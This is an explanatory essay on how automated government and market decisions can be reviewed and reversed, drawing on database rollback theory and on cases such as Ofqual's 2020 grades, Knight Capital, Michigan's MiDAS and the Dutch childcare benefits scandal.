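People can feel that they have control over a decision when they have hardly any. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to predict students' test scores. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Just under half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70% chose it when they could adjust them, and the share was almost the same whether the limit was ten points or two. A two-point adjustment could at best reduce the average error to 15.5 points. An agency could therefore persuade staff to accept a program by letting them make adjustments that hardly affect its output.

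In other cases the feeling reflects real power. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group, then let the group change the result. Explaining the outcome sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair, but letting people adjust it consistently made it seem fairer. They could still move the goods, whereas Ruth can't change what happened on a rent day that has passed. A late appeal may therefore satisfy her less, and give her less reason to be satisfied.

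*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. One reason they gave for finding a process fair was that it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers would correct more mistakes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that many public submissions on AI policy called for human review, but few addressed whether a process built to catch human errors would also catch an algorithm's.

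### What does a reviewer need?

Reviewers need the data and the rules as they stood when the software made the decision, as well as any new evidence the person affected can offer. If an official reruns Ruth's case with the same mistyped number, the program will stop her claim again and appear to confirm the first decision. If the employer has since corrected the number, the program will pass her, and the official may never learn why it stopped her payments. If the program uses a machine-learning model, the developer may also have retrained it in the meantime. Without the old inputs and the old version of the program, the official may be able to correct Ruth's claim but can't find the fault.

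Reviewers need the authority to change the result and enough time to look for reasons to do so. If reading a set of bank statements takes ten minutes and the target is six minutes per file, most officials will accept the program's answer, however independent they are. Someone other than the original decision-maker should do the review, preferably someone whose manager isn't responsible for the first decision.

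Requiring paperwork only for overrides pushes officials towards agreeing with the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing, and checking a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Few offices would think to check agreements, because an agreement doesn't look like a problem.

### What a low override rate can't tell us

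Agencies often know what share of decisions their reviewers change. In another invented example, three agencies each review 1,000 decisions and change 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| | Wrong before review | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Agency B | 200 | 16 | 4 | 188 |
| Agency C | 200 | 4 | 16 | 212 |

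Agency A has good software and careful reviewers. Agency B has bad software, and its reviewers miss nearly everything. At Agency C the reviewers might as well be picking files at random, and they leave things worse than they found them. The reason is that the override rate adds together two quite different things:

**override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f**

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse, and *f* is the share of right decisions that they reverse. A low reversal rate can come from a small *e* or a small *d*, so the rate alone doesn't prove that the software is good or that nobody is really reviewing. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it may result from alert reviewers, terrible software or a habit of ignoring good advice.

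The override rate can change even when the software and the reviewers' skill stay the same. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations and hoped that an evaluator would extend their contracts. Those who knew that the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI followed it less often and were less accurate. The drop in reliance was as large as if the other workers had rejected 14% of the recommendations they accepted. An agency that tells its reviewers it is watching their override rate should expect more overrides, some of them wrong.

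## Why is one decision hard to reverse once others depend on it?

When later decisions have relied on a wrong one, a reviewer has to change those decisions too or leave part of the mistake in place. Even a reviewer who is independent, well informed and unhurried may therefore be unable to correct one person's case without harming somebody else. Ruth's case didn't raise this problem, because paying her took nothing from any other claimant.

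### Four applicants and three flats

Suppose a housing office has three flats, X, Y and Z, and four applicants. A fixed-rule program takes the applicants in order of score and gives each one the flat they like best among those still free. Ana will take only X. Ben prefers X and would accept Y. Cem prefers Y and would accept Z. Dee will take only Z. The correct order is Ana, Ben, Cem, Dee, but somebody mistypes Ana's score and the program deals with her last.

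| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | X | Y | Z | nothing |
| Result with the error | nothing | X | Y | Z |

One wrong score changed all four outcomes, although the office's information about Ben, Cem and Dee was correct. All three gained from a mistake they did nothing to cause.

If an official notices the error before the office makes any offers, they can correct the score and run the program again. This takes a few minutes and nobody loses a home. Once three households have moved in, each way of helping Ana has a drawback.

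| Correction | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everyone | X | Y | Z | nothing | Ben and Cem, who move to flats they like less, and Dee, who loses her home |
| Displace one person | X | nothing | Y | Z | Ben, who should have had a flat all along |
| Give Ana the next suitable vacancy | waits | X | Y | Z | Ana while she waits, and whoever would have had that vacancy |

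Moving everyone produces the correct result, but the moves have to happen in reverse order. Dee must leave Z before Cem can move in, Cem must leave Y before Ben can, and Ben must leave X before Ana can. Ana therefore gets her flat last, and a delay by any of the others keeps her waiting.

If only one person is displaced, it has to be Ben, because Ana wants only X. Evicting Dee, the one tenant with no claim to any flat, would free a flat that Ana doesn't want. Ben, who has the second-highest score, would therefore lose his home while two people with lower scores kept theirs.

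Most offices would probably offer Ana the next vacancy, since nobody has to move out. Part of the burden then falls on a stranger further down the waiting list, who waits longer and can't object because they will never learn why. The housing office bears none of the burden under any of these corrections unless somebody forces it to.

### How far can one decision reach?

Each applicant could choose only from the flats that earlier applicants had left, so we can draw their decisions as a chain of points, with an arrow from each decision to the next. Mathematicians call a drawing of points and arrows a *graph*. Here, an arrow means that the later decision depended on the earlier one.

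A graph with branches grows much faster than a chain. Say three other decisions use each decision, and this continues for three steps. The first decision then leads to 3 others, those lead to 9, and those to 27, so 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 decisions are involved, counting the first. A fourth step would bring the total to 121. (The totals are smaller if several arrows lead to the same decision.)

A decision that relied on a mistake isn't necessarily wrong. If a benefit goes to anyone earning under €30,000, and a person's record shows €22,000 when it should show €24,000, the decision about that benefit stays the same. Nobody needs to check the decisions that depend only on it. Suppose half of the decisions that used a changed result would themselves change. An official who starts from the first mistake and checks only decisions that used a changed result would recheck about 14, change about 7 and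 never need to open the other 25.

The official can do this only if there is a record of which inputs each decision used and where each input came from. Without that record, the office knows that a score was wrong but not who relied on it. It must then search every decision that might have used the score, or wait for people to complain. Complaints are a poor substitute for the record because Ben, Cem and Dee have no reason to complain, and someone three steps from the mistake will probably have no idea that Ana's score affected their case.

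### Commitment, rollback and compensation

Database engineers have worked on this problem for about fifty years. In a database, a *transaction* is a set of changes that belong together, such as taking money out of one account and putting it into another. The database can cancel a transaction and restore the old values until the transaction *commits*, which makes its changes permanent.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011) explains what happens when one transaction uses another's result too early. Suppose one transfer puts €100 into account A, and a second moves €90 from A to account B. If A was empty beforehand, cancelling the first transfer leaves no money for the second, so the database has to cancel the second too. It must then cancel any transaction that used the €90 in B. This is called *cascading rollback*, and the number of cancelled transactions can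 become unmanageable.

The usual protection is to make later transactions wait. If no transaction may read a value until the one that wrote it has committed, cancelling one transaction cannot force the cancellation of others. A housing office does the same if it treats its allocation as provisional and hands over the keys only after the deadline for objections has passed. The German rule that an objection suspends a decision also works this way. The drawback is that three flats stand empty for a month while four households wait.

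A transaction that takes hours or days can cause long delays, because it holds data that other transactions need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or *compensating transactions* amend the part that has already run.

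A compensating transaction offsets the effect of an earlier step without restoring the earlier state. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, give the example of a shop's stock; the numbers here are added for illustration. The shop has ten kettles. The first order reserves one, which leaves nine, and the second reserves two, which leaves seven. Then the payment for the first order fails. Restoring the stock to ten would erase the second order's reservation. Adding one kettle back gives the correct figure of eight.

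So compensation can work well even after other people have acted. When does it fail? Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, answer this with an exact test. Let *S* be the state of the database at the start. Let *X* be everything that happened, meaning the original transaction, the later ones that depended on it, and the compensation. Let *Y* be the dependent transactions alone, as they would have run if the original had never taken place. The compensation is *sound* if

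**X(S) = Y(S)**

or in words, if everyone ends up where they would have been without the mistake.

Their airline example fails the test. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has already turned away ten requests. One customer reserves the last five seats, so the system rejects another customer's request for three. Then the first customer cancels.

| | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
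|---|---|---|
| What happened, *X(S)* | 95 | 11 |
| Without the first customer, *Y(S)* | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation gave the seats back, but the second customer still has no booking and the plane has five empty seats. Korth and his co-authors call this outcome "intuitively acceptable", which is true of the airline's seat count but less obviously true for the customer. The cancellation could do more, such as moving people from a waiting list into the free seats, but only if someone built that in beforehand.

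They also prove that compensation is sound if its operations *commute* with those of the dependent transactions, meaning that the order makes no difference. Adding and subtracting commute, so the agency can add £360 to Ruth's account before or after any other payment and the total will be the same. A check such as "are there three seats left?" doesn't commute with a reservation, because the answer depends on which came first. Ana's case is much harder than Ruth's because each of the other applicants got a flat after a check that it was still free, and subtracting Ana's error afterwards doesn't repeat those checks.

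Some steps have no compensating action. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of a machine that pays out cash, and advise designers to put any such step last, after everything that could fail has succeeded. For the housing office, the last step would be handing over the keys. It would be a mistake to let tenants give notice on their old homes in week one if the scores aren't checked until week three.

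Software can also be unable to work out how to undo a process, and then, Stonebraker and colleagues write, a human has to "pick up the pieces". Their estimate is that handling errors takes up 90% of the code in applications of this kind, against 10% for the steps that run when all goes well. They offer this as experience, not measurement, and two of them work for a company that sells software for the purpose. But it suggests how much work an agency avoids if it automates a decision and leaves the undoing to its staff. The official who overrides the decision then gets exactly the cases that nobody planned for. (Developers are now applying the same ideas to undo tools for AI agents.)

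### Obstacles outside the database

Reversing the entries in a database doesn't move Ben out of flat X. He gave up his old tenancy when he got flat X, and his former landlord let his old flat to somebody who has never heard of Ana. All three relied on the result in good faith, meaning that they neither caused the error nor had reason to suspect it.

The law often protects such reliance. If a German authority wants to take back an unlawful decision that benefited someone, section 48 of the Administrative Procedure Act limits what it can do. It generally can't reclaim a payment that the recipient has already spent in good faith. Where the benefit was something other than money, it can withdraw the decision but must compensate the person for losses they suffered by relying on it. Section 50 largely removes this protection if the authority takes the decision back during a legal challenge by someone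 else whose rights it affects. So if the flats came by formal decision of a German city, Ben would have less protection against a prompt objection from Ana than against a correction two years later that the city made by itself. (His tenancy agreement would protect him separately.)

That seems a fair compromise, though it favours people who find out early. Ana's claim is as strong in the second year as it was in the first week, but the others' claims get stronger with every month they arrange their lives around the result. This is one reason stock exchanges set very short deadlines for cancelling mistaken share trades.

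Capacity cannot be recovered once somebody has used it. Ben has lived in X since March, and no later decision can give Ana those months. The same is true of a nursery place for last year, or a grant from a fund that is now empty. An office can hold back a few places to correct errors, but then it turns away people it could have served.

Circumstances also change, which makes the correct result harder to determine. Suppose the office discovers Ana's true score in September and runs the program again. Ben has had a child since March, and the extra points put him ahead of Ana. With September's data, the program gives X to Ben, nothing to Ana, Y to Cem and Z to Dee, the same result the error produced in March. An official who compared only the two results would conclude that the mistake had made no difference.

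With March's data, the program gives X to Ana. This second run shows what she should have had, while the first shows who would get the flats if they were free today. Only March's data can show whether the office wronged her. September's facts also matter in deciding what to do now, since it would be odd to evict a family with a baby because it had no baby in March.

### Chains of decisions in the Netherlands

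Dutch statutes do not define an automated administrative decision (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026, *Netherlands*), so the legal scholar Marlies van Eck wrote her own definition when she studied how such decisions depend on each other. *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (van Eck, 2019) defines an *automated chain decision* as one that a program makes without direct human involvement, using data passed through a chain of agencies, and that in turn influences another agency's decision. Van Eck examined fixed-rule programs. The dependence would be the same with machine learning, though it is harder to tell which input made a difference when a model weighs hundreds of them.

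One of her two cases was child benefit. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays it, decided 77% of applications with no human involvement. Some parents can also get a supplement called the child budget from a different agency, the Benefits Office of the tax administration. The first condition for the supplement is receiving child benefit. If the Social Insurance Bank wrongly refuses a parent child benefit, the parent will therefore lose both payments, even though the Benefits Office will have applied its own rule correctly.

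If the parent wins in court, Dutch law treats the quashed refusal as though it had never existed, which is the legal version of a full rollback. The Social Insurance Bank can easily carry out such a judgment. But van Eck found that agencies further along the chain may hesitate to revise their own decisions for fear of unforeseen consequences in their IT systems. This fear is easier to understand given the age of some of these systems. *No Taxation Without Automation* (van Eck, 2019) describes programs from the 1970s that were still doing bulk work in the Dutch tax administration. The court's judgment reaches the second agency as a legal fiction, which someone there has to turn into a compensating action.

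Her other case concerned income data. Employers send wage data to the tax administration, which fixes each person's official income after the end of the year and records it in a national database. Other agencies may use the figure, and for some decisions the law requires them to. People who don't have to file a tax return receive no formal decision about the figure at this stage. They can contest it only after another agency has used it in a decision about them.

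Van Eck's work was a qualitative study of two processes. It explains how an error travels but doesn't tell us how many do.

The case of a woman called Saskia shows how linked decisions can harm one person. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported it in 2018, and van Eck (2018) retells it in *Computerbesluiten bij de overheid; recht en rekenen*. Someone stole Saskia's car, but it stayed in her name in the register of the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The tax administration's program used the register to send her road tax assessments. The RDW's own program fined her for missing the car's compulsory roadworthiness tests, although she no longer had the car. The letters kept coming, her debts to the government grew, and she got into serious financial trouble. According to NRC's headline, she was stuck in the system for twenty years.

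Eventually the RDW took the car out of Saskia's name, but it refused to do so retroactively, citing the "purity of the system". In the terms used for Ruth, this was a reversal without repair. The change would have stopped new assessments, but the old ones still depended on the register entry for earlier years, which the RDW had left unchanged. If Saskia had received, say, four tax bills and one fine a year for twenty years, a retroactive correction would have meant reopening 100 decisions at two agencies.

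The purity argument is a reason against deleting the old entry for Saskia's car, but Saskia didn't need that. Police, insurers and buyers rely on a vehicle register to show who was answerable for a car on a given day. If officials could rewrite old entries freely, nobody could later work out why an agency had acted as it did. The RDW could have kept that history and still corrected it, because a database can store both the date from which a fact is true and the date on which somebody recorded it. The entry could then show that Saskia was not the car's keeper from the day of the theft, and that the RDW recorded this years later. As Colombo and Pace point out, compensation leaves the evidence of the wrong action in place and adds a correction.

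Van Eck points to a similar case that reached the European Court of Human Rights, *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012). People had used a man's stolen driving licence to register more than 1,700 vehicles in his name, and the RDW refused to cancel the registrations retroactively. The Court found that the authorities had violated his right to respect for private life by failing to invalidate the licence as soon as he reported it missing. Doing so would have prevented most of the registrations. So even though he won, the ruling was mainly about what the authorities should have done before the dependent decisions existed.

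The link between the vehicle register and motor vehicle tax, which affected Saskia, was the first automation of this kind in the Netherlands. It was introduced almost fifty years ago, according to Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*, and many more registers have followed. *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how the central system for data from the Dutch civil registry can exclude people from public services. Nouws and colleagues (2022) explain that a digital cage arises when algorithms and information systems are so rigid that automation creates its own reality. In that reality, Saskia owned a car, and each new tax bill became another official document recording her as the owner.

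Arjan Widlak goes further in the summary of a talk for NLUUG, a Dutch association of computing professionals. He argues that the government doesn't know who uses the data it shares or what an error in a register will cause, and can't correct its errors. The last claim is too sweeping, since the RDW did eventually change its register. But if he is right about the first, the government has no dependence graph, so an agency can correct its own entry and not know whom to tell.

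### When does separation limit the spread?

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why small failures in some systems, such as nuclear power stations, turn into disasters. Part of his answer is *tight coupling*, which means that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack. People can't pause the process to look for the fault, or switch to another method. In a loosely coupled system, they have time to notice a fault before it affects the next part.

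Perrow classed motor vehicle departments and welfare agencies as loosely coupled. That was reasonable for American offices in the early 1980s, when a clerk might have wondered why a woman who had reported a theft was still getting tax bills. Automatic data sharing removes that chance for a clerk to notice a problem. Perrow was also concerned about complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody expects. Research summarised by Leiden University links complexity in public programmes to more administrative errors.

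Separating two agencies' systems helps only if errors can be corrected between them. For child benefit, the Social Insurance Bank fills in part of the application form with data from other agencies, but it doesn't treat that data as final. A parent can change it, and an employee then investigates by hand. Telephone staff also have the authority and software to fix many problems immediately. These checks can keep a wrong entry in another agency's register from spreading further.

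The tax administration's gap was less effective. Its program set aside difficult cases for staff, but van Eck found that staff handled only some of them, chosen mostly for the risk of fraud. An error that cost the taxpayer money could therefore go through without staff checking it.

Separation can even make an error harder to fix once it has spread from one agency to another. If the second agency keeps its own copy of the wrong data, a correction in the first agency's register won't reach it, and the citizen has to persuade each office in turn. Shared registers exist partly to avoid this, since people state a fact once and, in principle, a single correction fixes it for every agency. Agencies should therefore delay or check new data before acting on it, but corrections should automatically reach every decision that used the old data.

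Colombo and Pace describe an older idea from computing that applies here. Each process declares in advance how it will use a shared resource. It may only read the value, in which case later changes don't matter to it. It may be *dependent*, which means that it needs to be told of any change and can give up the resource. Or it may be *committed*, and unable to give it up. A benefits agency that used somebody's official income could register as dependent, and reopen its decision when the figure changed. An agency that evicts people based on a shared record is committed, and should check the record itself before it acts.

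The same approach works for chains of AI systems. Herrmann describes a warehouse in which one AI component decides to reorder goods and another chooses the supplier and schedules the transport. He wants a person to be able to review the order, and change its timing or quantity, before the next step begins. An override at that point affects only one decision, but once the supplier has shipped, it also affects a contract, a delivery and a production plan.

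When one system optimises several services together, its decisions are hard to reverse separately. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, an opinion article (Santoro, 2026), describes an imaginary city that runs traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets through a single system. Money gradually drifts towards the neighbourhoods that already do well, yet no single decision is clearly wrong. The example illustrates a drawback of merging systems that used to be separate, since an official who wanted to reverse one street's share of the budget would have to reopen everyone else's.

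Critics have objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure how tightly coupled a system is, so people tend to judge it after the accident. For automated decisions, an agency can measure it fairly simply by comparing how long it usually takes to find and correct a wrong entry with how long it takes before another decision uses that entry. If corrections take four weeks and the next agency collects the data every night, nearly every error will spread before anyone corrects it. The agency can then speed up its corrections or slow down the sharing. For most registers, delaying only the entries that would take something away from a person would have few drawbacks.

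## What was restored when large automated outcomes were reversed?

Governments and stock exchanges have sometimes had to undo thousands of automated outcomes at once, and the people affected got back very different amounts. English students had new exam grades within days, while Dutch parents whom the tax administration had wrongly treated as cheats were still waiting for part of their compensation in 2026. The table compares four cases: the grades a formula set for English school-leavers, mistaken share trades on American exchanges, fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

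| | English grades | American share trades | Michigan fraud findings | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What took effect | Grades, and the university places that depended on them | Purchases and sales at mistaken prices | Debts, penalties, seizures of wages and tax refunds | Stopped benefits and demands to repay whole years |
| Time until it stopped | 4 days | About 20 minutes (2010) and 45 minutes (2012) | About 22 months | About 14 years |
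| Time until repair | Days for grades, up to a year for some places | Hours, for the cancelled trades | About two more years for the case reviews, seven for a settlement | Still incomplete in 2026 |
| Earlier record that could replace the result | A teacher's grade for nearly every student | The price just before the error | The original benefit award | Incomplete files and the parents' own accounts |
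| Not restored | A year, for students who had to wait for a place | Losses on trades just inside the limit | Homes and credit, if the claimants' allegations are true | Years of family life, health, homes |

Most of the automation in these cases followed fixed rules. The Dutch tax administration also used a model that learned from data, but only to choose whom to check.

### England's four-day reversal

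In spring 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted a *centre assessment grade* for each student in each subject, meaning the grade the student would most likely have got in the exam. They based it on evidence such as mock exams and coursework, according to *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020*. Schools also ranked their students. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, turned to teachers because they knew best how their students compared with each other, according to its *Executive summary* (2020).

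A formula then adjusted the grades to fit each school's past results. If hardly anyone at a school had ever earned the top grade in physics, the formula awarded few in 2020 and gave them to the students the teachers had ranked highest. On 12 August, the day before A-level results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) still defended this as the fairest approach available. About 39% of the grades were lower than those the teachers had submitted. On 17 August Ofqual dropped the formula, and its chair announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that students would get the teachers' grades instead.

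Ofqual could act this quickly because the exam boards already held a second grade for nearly everyone. Suppose a student, Priya, needed AAB for university, and her school had submitted AAB but the formula had given her ABB. A computer could compare the two grades in each subject and keep the higher one, without anyone reopening her coursework or hearing her side. The exam board Pearson (2020) told schools that it would hide the calculated grades from 00:01 on 18 August while it prepared the new results.

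The correction also didn't lower any student's grade. Ofqual applied the change retrospectively, and students whose formula grade was higher than their teacher's grade kept the formula grade, according to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020*. No student was in the position of Dee, who would have lost her flat if the housing office had corrected Ana's score.

Individual appeals could not have achieved this. Gavin Williamson (2020), the education secretary, said on 18 August that the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. One obstacle was the number of students. Another was that the formula's grades within a school, unlike teachers' grades, depended on one another, so a panel that raised one student's grade and kept the school's overall pattern would have had to lower another's.

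The replacement grades weren't accurate, though. Teachers had been generous, more so in some subjects than in others, which was why a formula had been used. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020. Students from other years had to compete for jobs and courses with people who had been graded more leniently. Some private candidates had no teacher's grade, because they had studied outside any school that could provide one, and so gained nothing from the reversal.

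University places were harder to give back because other applicants had taken some of them. English universities make offers that depend on grades, and from 13 August they turned down applicants who had missed the required grades and gave the places to others. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 160,000 students had higher grades after the reversal. Around 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice. Of the other 60,000, about 15,000 now met the conditions of the university that had turned them down.

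To make room, the government lifted its limit on student numbers for that year, and then its separate limits on medicine and dentistry. Universities agreed to honour the old offers if they had space, and otherwise to offer a place in 2021. No student accepted on 13 August had to give up their place.

This was possible because the government could create university places faster than a housing office can create flats. A lecture course can take another twenty students far more easily than a teaching hospital can. The reversal crowded some courses, drew applicants away from less popular universities, and made some students wait. Priya's grade would have been fully restored within a week, but she would still have lost a year if her course was full.

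### Cancelling share trades

American stock exchanges have written rules for undoing trades. If a trade's price was far enough from a *reference price*, usually the last price before the trouble started, the exchange can declare the trade "clearly erroneous" and cancel it. In 2010, shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade, so an exchange that acted the same evening could cancel the trade before any shares or money had moved.

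The exchanges cancelled some trades after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. These were *stub quotes*, which professional traders had posted only because exchange rules required them to quote a price at all times. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their prices at 2.40 that afternoon. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchanges cancelled these after the market closed but let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand.

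A fixed threshold is quick to apply but can treat similar trades near it very differently. Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2.40. An investor whose automatic sell order went through at $15 got the share back, because $15 is 62.5% below $40. Another investor who sold at $17, which is 57.5% below, did not get the share back and lost $23.

Cancelling a trade could also harm somebody who had relied on it. Suppose a trader bought 100 of those shares at $15 and sold them ten seconds later at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, because $30 is only 25% below $40. The trader now owes the second buyer 100 shares and has to buy them at $40, losing $1,000. Traders who fear this have a reason to stop trading in a crash, and fewer buyers make the crash worse. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the two American market regulators,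 the CFTC and SEC, says many traders complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% line through an opaque process.

In September 2010, regulators approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. If an error affected more than 20 stocks, an exchange would cancel only trades at least 30% away from the reference price. Few trades met that threshold in the next large error.

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, began sending unintended orders. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, where the new instructions set off a disused function. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, 212 small customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 shares in 45 minutes. Staff who were watching tried to intervene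 by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which caused those servers to send unintended orders too.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the shares, because prices in most of the others had not moved close to 30%. The SEC counted 37 shares whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A more generous rule would have rescued Knight at the expense of the people on the other side of those four million trades, who had bought and sold in good faith and often traded again within seconds. Knight lost over $460 million and survived only with emergency money from investors.

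The outcome seems fair to me only in part.

Knight paid for its own mistake, which a benefits office rarely does, but the loss also fell on shareholders and employees who had no part in the faulty installation.

Regulators have since relied less on cancelling trades and more on preventing bad ones. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed clearer rules on breaking trades, as well as upper and lower price limits that would keep real trades away from the extreme prices of stub quotes. The SEC banned stub quotes in late 2010. Its Market Access Rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed set financial limits or look mistaken, before those orders reach an exchange. Since 2013 exchanges have also blocked trades outside a moving price band. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five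 minutes, and wider near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's servers malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined the firm $12 million. A check before execution protects people only if it is built properly, but when it works, nobody has to decide afterwards which of two innocent traders should bear the loss.

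### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a fixed-rule program called MiDAS in October 2013. For about 22 months, the program made fraud findings without human involvement. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, describes how it worked. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it had to treat the claimants' account as true.

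According to that account, MiDAS compared claims with records from employers and government, and spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. The Australian welfare programme known as Robodebt averaged income in a similar way. Suppose Maria earns $520 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no earnings for them. Averaging turns her $2,600 into $200 a week, so she appears to have hidden $1,600 over the eight weeks she claimed.

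The program then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to an online agency account that many former claimants no longer checked. The questionnaire didn't say which income was in dispute. A wrong answer, or no answer within ten days, could lead to a finding of deliberate fraud. The person then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a disputed $1,000 became a debt of $5,000. They had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *The Reversal Gap*.

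The state auditor confirmed some of these allegations in April 2016, finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The value of *n* in the formula for appeals was therefore low.

A count of about 22,000 of the findings then showed that around 93% did not involve fraud. The appeals court credited this count to the state's Auditor General, while Michigan Public (2016) described it as a state review. The agency went on to re-examine about 28,000 more cases from 2013 to 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. The 93% figure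 therefore doesn't apply to every accusation the agency made.

Robert Charette's 2018 article on MiDAS in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, gives the final tally. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the program made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so their involvement may not explain the lower error rate. Even so, a 44% error rate is too high for staff involvement to count as much of a safeguard.

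In August 2015 the agency brought back human review for new findings. The old findings remained in force, along with the debts, seizures and missed deadlines. The agency could have fallen back on its earlier decision to grant each of these people benefits, although Zinner writes that Michigan had no fallback comparable to the English teachers' grades. It could have cancelled every finding that the program had made alone, returned the money, and accused people again where an official found evidence. By Charette's figures, that would have immediately cleared about 34,000 wrongly accused people and, for the time being, about 6,000 rightly accused ones. Michigan instead went through the files one by one while the wrongly accused waited, whereas England accepted inflated grades for the sake of speed.

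The agency had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. According to Michigan Public, the fund that received fraud penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The fund also held penalties from people who had committed fraud, so its balance is not a measure of how much the state owed.

Claimants sued for the harm itself in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* and nearly lost because of the filing deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the seizure of their money, not from the notice of the finding, so a person who never saw the notice could still sue in time. In 2022 the court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Bridge Michigan reports that the state settled for $20 million that autumn. Split equally among the roughly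 40,000 people flagged, that would have been $500 each.

The parties settled, so no trial tested the worst individual allegations. Patti Jo Cahoo alleged that she learned of a 2014 fraud finding more than a year later, when the agency refused a new claim, and that her landlord evicted her after she failed to pay rent. If so, neither a refund nor a settlement can restore her tenancy. Kristen Mendyk alleged that a finding she discovered three years late drove her into bankruptcy.

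### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents an advance towards childcare and works out the exact amount later. Between about 2005 and 2019 the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or carelessness, stopped their benefits and told them to pay back money they had long since spent on childcare.

An algorithm played a part in the scandal, but accounts often overstate its role. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in this model, and called the practice discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received a high-scoring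 file got no explanation of the score. The model therefore helped decide who came under suspicion, and exposed people without a Dutch passport to more checks.

It did not set the size of the debts. Officials and courts long read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a mother received €12,000 for a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €150 of her own contribution to the nursery. Under that reading, she had to repay all €12,000, even if the nursery had looked after her child every day. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, did not abandon this interpretation until October 2019.

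Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents at once, for example because they suspected the childcare agency that the parents used. The signs of official bias that the government now looks for are all about conduct of this kind. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister in charge of the repair, lists five:

- stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case;
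- demanding too wide a range of documents;
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- failing to ask for missing information;
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

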